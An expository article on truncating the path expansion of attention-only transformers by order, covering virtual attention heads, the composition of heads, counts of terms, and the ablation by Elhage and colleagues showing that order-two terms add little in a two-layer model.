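# Truncating the Path Expansion of Attention-Only Transformers by Order

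## The path expansion and what "order" counts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which apply a non-linear function at each position separately. To study how transformers make predictions, researchers sometimes train a simplified version without the MLPs, called an *attention-only transformer*. These are weak language models, but when the amount each position takes from every earlier one is held fixed, their output is a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the prediction. This sum is the *path expansion*. The *order* of a route is the number of attention heads it passes through in succession, which can be zero. The practical question is how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the low-order terms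 are kept.

The standard account is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021), which writes out the expansion for one- and two-layer models and uses it to infer the models' behaviour from their weights. It credits an earlier derivation of the same structure to *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which used it in a proof about what happens to information in very deep stacks of attention layers.

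### From tokens to loss

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At every position it predicts the next token. An *embedding* matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, typically of 768 numbers in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. That vector starts the *residual stream*, a running total at each position to which every later component adds its output. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ converts the total into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities.

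The *loss* measures how bad the model's predictions are. It is the average, over a body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and it is measured in *nats*. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. Each one-nat reduction corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

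*Attention heads* are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each attention layer has several heads (typically 12 in the models in question) that work in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. Each head determines which positions to take information from and what information to move. To weight the source positions, the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies a softmax to the scores. This gives positive weights that add up to one. The weights for all positions form the *attention pattern* $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$. To move the information, the head uses a value matrix $W_V$ to compress the residual stream at each source position to a short vector, usually 64 numbers.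 It then averages these vectors using the weights in $A$, expands the average back to full size with an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

Queries and keys matter only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the *QK circuit*, and values and outputs only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the *OV circuit*. With the pattern in hand, a head's output at position $i$ is

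$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

If $A$ is fixed, this is a linear map, so doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. All of the head's non-linearity comes from the softmax that produced $A$. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment that runs the same model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second forces each head to use its recorded pattern instead of computing a new one. The second run gives the same output as the first, but the logits are now a linear function of the input tokens. Patterns reused this way are called *frozen patterns*, and everything that follows depends on them.

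Elhage and colleagues write a head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where $A$ mixes information across positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Applying them in either order gives the same result.

### Multiplying out two layers

Write $H_1$ for the combined action of all the heads in the first layer, so that $H_1 = \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, and $H_2$ for the same thing in the second. Because each layer adds its output to what was already in the stream, the first layer turns $x$ into $(1 + H_1)x$, and the second multiplies the result by $(1 + H_2)$. With frozen patterns both factors are linear, and ordinary algebra applies:

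$$(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1) = 1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1 .$$

Put the embedding on the right and the unembedding on the left, and each piece becomes a route from tokens to logits.

- The 1 becomes the *direct path*, $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity on positions. It has order zero.
- Each head in $H_1$ or $H_2$ gives a *single-head term*, $A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, of order one.
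- Each pair of heads in $H_2 H_1$ gives a *virtual attention head*, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$, of order two.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same three-way split for a simplified two-layer model. It treats vectors as rows, so its matrices run in the opposite order, from embedding on the left to unembedding on the right. It calls the single-head terms "full OV circuits".

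The direct path is the most limited term because it moves no information between positions. It depends only on the current token, so at best it can reproduce *bigram* statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. In a model with no attention layers, $W_U W_E$ is the whole model, and training should push it towards the logarithms of those frequencies. In a larger model, other terms capture some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path supplies the rest. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama", which often follows "Barack" for no general grammatical reason.

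A single-head term adds information from elsewhere in the text. When a head at the current token gives an earlier token a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention, it adds $A_{ij}$ times the earlier token's column of $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call the three tokens involved a *skip-trigram*: the earlier token, the current token (which affects how much attention the earlier one gets) and the candidate for the next position. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the logit of "mind". Much of what heads in one-layer models do is simple copying, which makes a token that gets attention more likely to occur again. By a summary measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model did a significant amount of copying.

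Separating "where" from "what" also causes errors. The OV circuit acts only on the source token, not the current one, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this sort in trained weights.

The skip-trigram picture describes what a single-head term does to the logits once the attention pattern is known, but not how that pattern arises. Attention weights at a position add up to one, so more attention on one token leaves less for the others, and the share that "keep" receives depends on everything else in the context. One attention layer can therefore compute things that no fixed list of independent skip-trigrams could.

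Virtual heads take a little more work. Let the first head write to position $j$, and let the second read from position $j$ and write to position $i$. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\sum_j A^{h_2}_{ij} W_{OV}^{h_2} \Big( \sum_k A^{h_1}_{jk} W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k \Big) = \sum_k \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_k .$$

The right-hand side has the same form as an ordinary head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. The pattern is valid because a product of matrices whose rows each sum to one also has rows that sum to one, a fact Dong and colleagues use.

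Two heads that mostly attend to the previous token can together act as a head that mostly attends two tokens back, though neither does so alone. Suppose the first head puts 0.9 of its weight one position back and 0.1 on the current position, and the second splits its weight 0.8 and 0.2. The product of their patterns puts 0.72 of its weight two positions back (0.8 × 0.9), 0.26 one position back, and 0.02 on the current position. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads in trained models but no heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide any benefit of attending there. In principle, a head that finds the previous clause and a head that finds the subject of a clause could also compose to find the subject of the previous clause.

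A virtual head also depends on how the two heads' weights line up. The first head writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and the second reads only from a 64-dimensional subspace. If the two subspaces are orthogonal, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is zero and the term vanishes whatever the attention patterns are. A 768-dimensional stream has plenty of room for such subspaces. Elhage and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues describe a score for this alignment, the Frobenius norm of the product matrix divided by the product of the two factors' norms. The score takes little compute and needs no text, but it ignores where the heads attend, so it cannot show whether the composed head is ever useful for prediction.

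### Three ways for heads to compose

An earlier head's output can reach a later head through the later head's queries and keys as well as its values, since all three read from the residual stream. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) defines the three cases. In *Q-composition*, the earlier output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what that head attends to. In *K-composition*, it passes through the key matrix and changes how a source position matches incoming queries. In *V-composition*, it passes through the value matrix and changes the information that the later head moves, which creates a virtual attention head.

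Neel Nanda illustrates all three in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in", after which the model should predict "Paris".

- If an earlier component has registered at "in" that "located" came just before, and so that a place name is due, a later head can use this in its query. That is Q-composition.
- If an earlier component has marked "Tower" as the last token of a proper noun, a later head can use the mark as a key and find the right position. That is K-composition.
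- If an earlier component has stored at "Tower" the information that the thing is in Paris, a later head can carry that information to "in". That is V-composition.

Order counts only V-composition, because V-composed heads collapse into a single object of the same type. When one head moves information that another head has already moved, the combined effect is still a movement of information. Q- and K-composition change an attention pattern through a softmax, so they do not collapse in this way.

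A second-layer head computes its attention scores from a product of two residual streams, one on the query side and one on the key side. With 12 heads in the first layer, each stream is a sum of 13 pieces (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so each score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term involves only the raw embeddings, 12 involve a first-layer head on the query side alone, 12 involve one on the key side alone, and 144 involve first-layer heads on both sides. Elhage and colleagues regard this richer attention as probably the most radical difference between a two-layer model and a one-layer one.

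The order of a term does not count the computation that produced the attention patterns. Once the patterns are frozen, the recorded table $A^{h_2}$ includes all 169 contributions, and the head's own term is still $A^{h_2} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E$, of order one. A term of order one can thus depend on two heads working in sequence, with the first affecting where the second attends. A low order means that the content moved few times on its way to the output, but the computation behind the term may still be deep.

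### How many terms there are

Counting is straightforward. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, a term of order $k$ passes through heads in $k$ of the layers and skips the others. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the layers, and then $H$ choices of head in each, which gives the count that Dong and colleagues state:

$$\binom{L}{k} H^k .$$

Summed over all orders this comes to $(1+H)^L$, as one would expect from a product of $L$ factors with $1 + H$ pieces each.

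| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 12 heads | 1 | 24 | 144 | none | 169 |
| 6 layers of 12 heads | 1 | 72 | 2,160 | 34,560 | 4,826,809 |
| 12 layers of 12 heads | 1 | 144 | 9,504 | 380,160 | about 23 trillion |

In the twelve-layer model, orders eleven and twelve have about 8.9 trillion terms each, and together they make up more than three quarters of the total. *Truncation* at order two, which keeps only the terms of order two or lower, would leave 9,649 terms, or roughly one in 2.4 billion.

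These counts support two opposite expectations. One is that the long terms must matter because there are so many of them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary head, with its own attention pattern and 64 dimensions, is wasteful for a small job like checking nearby verbs for tense, and that virtual heads might do many such jobs without a dedicated head for each. They speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

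The terms are not independent, however, because all 23 trillion are products of the twelve-layer model's 144 patterns and 144 OV matrices. Dong and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that the long terms matter much. They proved that in a network of pure attention, with no MLPs and no *skip connections* (the additive structure that lets a path bypass a layer), the vectors at all positions converge towards one another extremely fast as depth grows, provided the weights are not too large. From this they infer that networks with skip connections rely heavily on their short paths. The theorem covers only the case in which every path has full length, but the inference still makes truncation look less risky than the number of terms alone suggests.

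### What the simple algebra leaves out

*Biases*, the constant vectors that many layers add to their outputs, don't complicate the path expansion. In an attention-only model they mostly multiply out to a constant added to the logits, and Dong and colleagues show that their total contribution is a single term, regardless of the number of layers and heads.

The terms of the expansion also depend on how the model encodes position. The models in *A Mathematical Framework* add position information only to the queries and keys, so it can influence the attention patterns but never enters the content that heads move. The same is true of the rotary method now common in language models, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and leaves the OV matrix fixed. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, instead adds a position vector to the residual stream. Every term then has a second part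 that carries position, and the direct path can express a little more than bigrams. A proposal called *RoVE* (2026) makes the values position-dependent as well as the queries and keys, so a head's effective OV matrix varies with the distance between source and destination. Such a model is still linear when the patterns are frozen, but each single-head term splits into one piece per distance, so there are many more matrices to read.

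*Layer normalisation* complicates the expansion. Most transformers rescale the residual stream every time a layer reads from it, by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division is linear up to a constant, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the input. If one also records the standard deviations from the intact model and treats them as constants, the expansion still works, with each term multiplied by a scale factor. Elhage and colleagues point out that routes through different layers have different factors, so one cannot simply compare the importance of virtual heads built from different layers.

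The path expansion does not extend to MLPs, because an MLP applies a non-linear function to the residual stream. Its output for the sum of two inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each. Freezing the attention patterns does not change this, and MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

### Why anyone would want to cut the sum short

Reading a model from its weights means multiplying out matrices such as $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ and inspecting their entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 25 of these matrices up to order one, already far too many entries for a person to read without summary statistics or a search for the largest values. Order two adds another 144 matrices. If those contribute little, an analyst can leave them out.

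Low-order terms are also easier to interpret individually. When a head acts alone, its attention pattern shows which position the information came from. In a virtual head, the second head's pattern may not show the original source. For example, the second head may attend to position 40 and pick up information that the first head moved there from position 7.

Deep networks of other types present the same problem on a larger scale. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count about $10^{28}$ routes in a 12-layer MLP with 128 neurons per layer, and they describe characterising all the routes through a network as still prohibitive in general. They instead search for the strongest individual routes, whatever their length, with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of routes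 requested. This alternative to truncation by order finds strong long routes that truncation would delete, but it reveals little about large numbers of weak routes that have a significant combined effect.

In the same work, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The neuron was highly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. It had 16,384 routes to the output, and their strong positive and negative contributions cancelled. Likewise, the terms of some order in a transformer can have a small total effect without each being small. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the individual heads are doing, but it hardly matters for truncation, because terms that cancel can be dropped as long as they are all dropped together.

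The logits are a sum over paths, but the loss is not, because it applies a softmax and a logarithm to the logits. How much a term lowers the loss therefore depends on which other terms are already present. A virtual head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" lowers the loss a lot if no other term promotes "mind", but hardly at all if a single head has already made "mind" nearly certain. Because the loss does not split into separate contributions from each order, we can instead measure an order's *marginal loss reduction*, the fall in loss when we add its terms to those of all lower orders.

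## A two-layer language model: the measurement and its result

Elhage and colleagues measured marginal loss reductions in a language model with two attention layers of 12 heads each and no MLPs. Its path expansion has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads. They chose the model because it looked like the simplest available case of heads composing, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from it.

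They had already decided from the weights to ignore the virtual heads, and they ran the measurement to check that decision. The measurement was an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a model to see what changes.

### What the weights suggested

The evidence from the weights was the alignment score for pairs of heads. For a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the V-composition score is

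$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two separate norms removes the effect of each head's overall size. For K-composition, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ replaces $W_{OV}^{h_2}$, and for Q-composition, $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^\top$ replaces it.

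The score can reach 1, but useful values are much lower. If two heads are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected squared score is one over the width of the residual stream, which gives a score of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in a stream of 768 dimensions. Two heads that use exactly the same 64 dimensions, with equal weight on each, score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the typical score of random matrices of the same shapes and found that most pairs of trained heads scored well below it, meaning they interact less than they would by chance.

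In the original figure, only K-composition stood out, and it involved only one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from that head were *induction heads*, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues saw no significant V-composition.

That figure was wrong. Chris Olah, one of the authors, later published a correction that traced the error to a software library the team had written for fast arithmetic on low-rank matrices. The library reordered matrix products to save computation. Reordering is harmless for traces and eigenvalues, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. A small example is

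$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Here $AB$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$, with norm 1. Both products have trace zero and only zero eigenvalues.

For K-composition, the faulty code measured something close to how much a second-layer head builds its *query* from the subspace that a first-layer head writes to. An induction head should do this with the output of the previous-token head, so the figure highlighted that pair and filtered out most other composition. The corrected figure still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. Olah wrote that the model has more composition than the original figure suggested, though he mentions no new V-composition when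 describing the changes.

The bug affected no other figure, and the ablation does not use these scores. But the correction weakens the original reason for ignoring virtual heads, so the case for ignoring them now depends more on the ablation.

Even correct scores for individual virtual heads would not have ruled out a large combined effect, because 144 small effects could add up. Suppose each head changes the logit of the correct token by 0.01. If all the changes are positive, they total 1.44, which multiplies the odds of that token against any other by about 4.2. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.12, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.13. The actual total depends on the text and the attention patterns as well as the weights, and Elhage and colleagues ran the ablation to rule out a large combined effect.

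### Four runs of the same model

Removing an ordinary head is easy, because the model computes its output as a vector, which can be multiplied by zero. A virtual head has no vector of its own, because a second-layer head produces a single output that mixes what it read from the embeddings with what it read from the first layer. One could compute every term of the expansion separately, but this would be very slow, and the running time would grow exponentially with depth.

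Elhage and colleagues instead run the whole model several times, each time substituting head outputs saved from the previous run. Let $x$ be the embedded text, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the two layers with frozen attention patterns, as in the expansion $(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1)$.

Run 1 is an ordinary run that records all the attention patterns. Every later run forces the heads to use these patterns.

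In run 2, each layer computes and saves its output but adds nothing to the residual stream. The first layer reads $x$ and saves $H_1x$. Since the stream has not changed, the second layer also reads $x$ and saves $H_2x$. The unembedding then receives $x$ alone, so this run's loss is the loss of the direct path.

In run 3, each layer again computes and saves a new output, but it adds the output saved in run 2 to the stream. The first layer adds $H_1x$. The second layer reads $x + H_1x$ and saves $H_2(x + H_1x)$, but it adds $H_2x$. The stream ends as $x + H_1x + H_2x$, which contains the direct path and all the single-head terms but no virtual heads.

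Run 4 repeats the procedure with the values saved in run 3. The second layer adds $H_2(x + H_1x) = H_2x + H_2H_1x$, which again includes the virtual-head term $H_2H_1x$.

| Run | First layer saves | Second layer saves | Stream at the end | Orders included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $H_1x$ | $H_2x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| 3 | $H_1x$ | $H_2(x + H_1x)$ | $x + H_1x + H_2x$ | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | $H_1x$ | $H_2(x + H_1x)$ | $x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x$ | 0, 1 and 2 |

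For example, let $x = 1$, and suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second by 0.4. Run 2 saves 0.5 and 0.4 and ends with 1. Run 3 ends with 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, and its second layer saves 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Run 4 ends with 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, which matches the full product 1.5 × 1.4. Run 3 is 0.2 short of this because it lacks the order-two term, 0.4 × 0.5.

The same procedure works at any depth. If the saved outputs contain all terms up to order $n$, then in the next run each layer reads a stream containing those terms, and passing through one more head produces terms up to order $n + 1$. A model with $L$ layers therefore needs $L + 2$ runs, one to record the patterns and one for each order from zero to $L$. The twelve-layer model with 23 trillion terms needs 14 runs. The procedure covers every path of a given order exactly, so sampling is unnecessary.

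The marginal loss reduction for order one is the loss of run 2 minus the loss of run 3, and for order two it is the loss of run 3 minus the loss of run 4.

The last run should give the same loss as the first, which is a useful check on the code, but this check can't detect a failure to freeze the patterns. If they aren't frozen, the first layer still reads the correct input in every run, so its saved output is correct. In run 3 the second layer then reads the correct stream, computes its normal pattern and saves its normal output, so run 4 still reproduces the intact model. The error affects only the runs in between, which are the ones that matter for truncation.

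Freezing the attention patterns matters because the second layer receives only the embeddings in run 2. If its heads computed new patterns there, any head whose pattern depends on the first layer's output would attend to the wrong places. The outputs saved for run 3 would then lack Q- and K-composition as well as V-composition, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

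Each head attends only to the current position and earlier ones, so the recorded patterns do not reveal the next token to the truncated model. But the patterns come from the full model, and someone still has to run both layers to obtain them. Truncation at order one therefore simplifies an explanation but doesn't give a smaller model that could run on its own.

### How much the virtual heads added

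Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect" in this model. They concluded that people trying to understand two-layer attention-only models should prioritize the direct path and the single-head terms. They added that the result concerns only V-composition and gives no reason to ignore Q- or K-composition.

They also split the single-head terms by layer, and the result led them to recommend concentrating on the second-layer heads. The outputs saved in run 2 are enough for such a split, because one can add $H_1x$ to the stream without $H_2x$, or the reverse, and compare the losses.

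It makes sense that the second layer would contribute more, because its heads can use the first layer's output to choose where to attend, and with frozen patterns all of that benefit counts towards their own terms. A head's own term can therefore be a misleading measure of its importance. For example, the induction heads depend completely on the previous-token head, but it helps them by shaping their attention patterns, so none of that help counts towards its own term.

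The small effect of order two also rules out the possibility that virtual heads were erasing information from the residual stream, at least on a scale that affects average loss. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in their models that some heads delete information. These heads attend mostly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. Suppose a first-layer head writes a vector that second-layer heads use for their queries or keys, but that would distort the prediction if it reached the unembedding. A second-layer head could erase it. The erasure passes through two heads, so it is a term of order two, and truncation at order one would leave the vector in place. If the model had relied heavily on such erasure, removing order two would have raised the loss a lot.

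Erasure does occur in other models. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* analyses a case in which later components remove what an earlier component wrote. In deep models, erasure could make truncation very inaccurate. If four layers each erase half of whatever is in the stream, each multiplies its input by 1 − 0.5, and the full model ends with $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ of the original. The terms from order zero to order four are 1, −2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.0625, so truncating at successive orders gives 1, −1, 0.5, 0 and 0.0625. The truncation at order one has the wrong sign and 16 times the correct magnitude, even though each layer only halves its input. With two such layers the problem is milder, and the totals are 1, 0 and 0.25.

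The speculation that virtual heads matter more in larger models rests partly on their greater number. A model with six layers of 12 heads has 30 virtual heads for every ordinary head. But the two-layer model already has six for every ordinary head, and they added little, so a large number of virtual heads is not enough by itself to make them matter.

### Why the sequence of addition matters

The algorithm always adds the orders from lowest to highest, and the virtual heads come last. Their position affects how much of the reduction in loss the algorithm attributes to them, because the loss is not a sum over terms.

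Suppose only two tokens are possible, and let $g$ be the logit of the correct one minus the logit of the other. As *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* points out, the gap between two logits equals the gap between the log-probabilities of the two tokens. With only two candidates this fixes both probabilities, and the loss is

$$\ell(g) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-g}\right) .$$

Suppose the direct path adds 0.5 to the gap, the single heads together add 2.0, and a virtual head adds 0.3. Before any of these is added, the gap is zero, so each token has probability one half and the loss is 0.693 nats.

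| Terms included | Logit gap | Loss in nats | Marginal reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 | – |
| Direct path | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.219 |
| Direct path and single heads | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.395 |
| All three | 2.8 | 0.059 | 0.020 |

In this sequence the virtual head reduces the loss by 0.020 nats, about 3% of the total reduction. If it comes straight after the direct path instead, the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.371. This reduction of 0.103 nats is about five times as large, although the change to the logits is the same.

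The difference arises because the loss flattens as the gap grows. A small increase in the gap lowers the loss by that increase times the probability of the wrong token, which is 0.38 at a gap of 0.5 but only 0.08 at 2.5. Once the single heads have made the model confident, increasing the gap further lowers the loss very little.

One could avoid choosing an order by averaging over all six orders of the three contributions, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value. The virtual head's average is 0.075 nats. This is a reasonable way to share out credit, but the relevant figure for truncation is 0.020 nats, the extra loss from dropping the virtual head and keeping everything else. The result of Elhage and colleagues measures this kind of extra loss. It does not establish that the virtual heads have only small effects on the logits, since some of what they do may duplicate what the single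 heads already do.

A term can also get more credit for coming last, if it corrects an error from the terms before it. Suppose the context leads the single heads to change the gap by −2.0 instead of +2.0. The gap is then −1.5, and the virtual head raises it to −1.2, which lowers the loss by 0.238 nats. If the virtual head were added straight after the direct path, it would still lower the loss by 0.103 nats. The average over a large text includes tokens where coming last increases a term's credit and tokens where it reduces it.

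The same issue arises in the more familiar practice of removing one head at a time. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) does this in image classifiers by setting one head's attention matrix to zero and measuring how much the probability of the correct class falls. Each head is therefore credited with the effect it would have if it were added after all the others. This removes more than one term of the expansion, because it deletes the head's single-head term, every virtual head that includes it, and its influence on where later heads attend.

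Removing heads one at a time can also hide their combined effect. In the two-token example, suppose two heads each add 2.0 to the gap, on top of 0.5 from the direct path. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.068 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.463, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. Elhage and colleagues therefore needed to remove all 144 virtual heads together, because even a perfect test of each head separately could have missed a large joint effect.

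In a two-layer model, order two is both the next order after the single heads and the last, so its marginal reduction equals the increase in loss from removing it from the full model. With more layers these are different quantities, because the marginal reduction for order two compares two truncated models, neither of which includes terms of order three or above. It could even be negative if those higher terms would have corrected an error in the order-two terms.

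### What to put in place of the missing output

In run 2, Elhage and colleagues replace every head's output with zero. This fits the algebra, since a missing term contributes nothing to a sum. But zero may be an unusual value for a head. If a head adds roughly the same vector at every position, later layers may have adapted to that vector during training, and setting the head's output to zero removes the vector along with the information.

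The usual remedy is to replace the head's output with its average. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) describes one version, which replaces a head's part of a layer's vector on every input with that part's average over a dataset. The head's importance is then how much this replacement lowers the accuracy of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some feature from the vector.

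Mean replacement would fit into the path algorithm with one change. In run 2, let the layers add their average outputs $m_1$ and $m_2$ where they previously added zero. The second layer then reads $x + m_1$ and saves $H_2(x + m_1)$. Run 3 ends with

$$x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2m_1 ,$$

and what remains for run 4 to add is $H_2(H_1x - m_1)$. Order two now includes only the part of the first layer's output that varies with the text. The constant part, $H_2m_1$, has moved down to order one. This seems the better place for it, because the weights in each row of an attention pattern sum to one, so averaging a constant vector over positions returns the same vector. Whatever the second layer attends to, $H_2m_1$ is therefore the same at every position and acts as a fixed adjustment to the logits. Mean replacement would also put $m_1$ and $m_2$ into the order-zero run, which would let that run capture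 how common each token is in general without relying on the direct path alone.

Another option is to replace a head's output with its output on other text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* does this to the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model, using random other sequences. The substitute is a realistic vector, but it can contain misleading information. For example, if an induction head was copying a name in the other sequence, its output will raise that name's logit here. The increase in loss then comes from both losing the right information and receiving the wrong information.

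Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so this method can never make a component look more important than zero or mean replacement does when all three are judged by the same loss. They report that it identifies the components relevant to recalling facts better than earlier methods. For truncation, it would give the most favourable case for leaving terms out, but it would require finding the best constant for each group of terms, and the simple sequence of runs would no longer be enough.

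### Fixed or recomputed normalisation

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use layer normalisation, but the published algorithm does not specify whether to reuse the recorded scale factors or recompute them. The choice makes no difference in the first layer, which reads the same embeddings in every run, but it matters when the second layer reads the stream and before the unembedding.

A truncated stream contains fewer vectors and will often be smaller. Suppose that just before the unembedding, the full stream has a standard deviation of 3 and the embedding alone has a standard deviation of 1. Run 2 divides the embedding by 3 if it uses the recorded value and by 1 if it recomputes the value, so recomputing makes every logit from the direct path three times as large. In the two-token example, the gap would grow from 0.5 to 1.5, and the direct path's loss would fall from 0.474 to 0.201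 nats. The marginal reduction attributed to the single heads would then shrink by more than half, although neither the weights nor the text has changed.

Recorded values keep the expansion exact and are better for measuring what each order contributes to the intact model. Recomputed values come closer to measuring how well the network would predict without the omitted terms, since a working network would normalise whatever stream it had. Both choices reproduce the original loss in the last run.

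### Average loss or particular tokens

Elhage and colleagues judged the terms by their effect on average loss, which can be small even when a term has a large effect on rare tokens. If the virtual heads reduced the loss by one nat on one token in 50 and had no effect elsewhere, their marginal reduction would be 0.02 nats. A researcher could ignore them when studying the model's general performance but would need them to explain its predictions on those tokens.

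Other measures can rank the same contributions differently. Accuracy changes only when the preferred answer changes. In the two-token example, the direct path alone already puts the correct token ahead, so the single heads and the virtual head add nothing to accuracy. The virtual head raises the probability of the correct token by 0.019 when added last and by 0.068 when added straight after the direct path, a ratio of 3.6, compared with about 5 for the loss. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the entire probability distribution changes when a head is removed. This measure detects shifts among the wrong answers, which don't affect the loss if the probability of the right answer stays the same.

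The result also depends on whether increases and decreases in loss can cancel. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes an experiment on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, trained on web text. *Path patching* replaces the activations along selected paths through a model with those from a different input and leaves the other paths unchanged. When the experimenters treated all paths through the two induction heads as unimportant, the loss on individual tokens changed by 0.702 nats on average. This figure ignores the direction of each change, so an increase of one nat on one token and a decrease of one nat on another average to one nat, even though the average loss would not change. The rise in average loss could therefore have been anything up to 0.702 nats. The figure also covers every path through those two heads, whether the heads act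 singly or as parts of virtual heads, so it cannot be compared with a marginal reduction for either order.

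## Induction heads: a two-layer computation counted as order one

Dropping the virtual heads has little effect on the two-layer model's performance, even though its layers work together. The induction heads attend to the right places only because of a first-layer head, and freezing the attention patterns preserves that effect.

### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a text has token A at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20. The model should predict B next.

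In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. It writes a transformed copy of A's embedding into the residual stream at position 6, in a subspace that B's embedding mostly doesn't use. The head does the same at every position, so each position now holds information about its own token and the one before.

In the second layer, the induction head at position 20 builds its query from A and its keys from the subspace that holds the records. The record at position 6 is A, so the key there matches the query and the head attends to position 6. The head's values come from the tokens' own embeddings, so it copies B from position 6, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

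Information about A moved from position 5 to position 6, where it affected only the attention pattern. Information about B moved from position 6 to position 20 and then to the logits. It passed through only one head, so its term, $A^{h_2} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E$, is of order one. The truncated model uses the recorded pattern, in which position 20 already attends to position 6, so B's logit still increases by the full amount even though no second-layer head reads anything from the first layer.

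The same two heads also form a virtual head, which carries A from position 5 to 6 and then to 20. If the induction head's OV circuit copied that record, it would promote A, the wrong token. Induction doesn't need this term, so dropping it in the truncation loses nothing useful.

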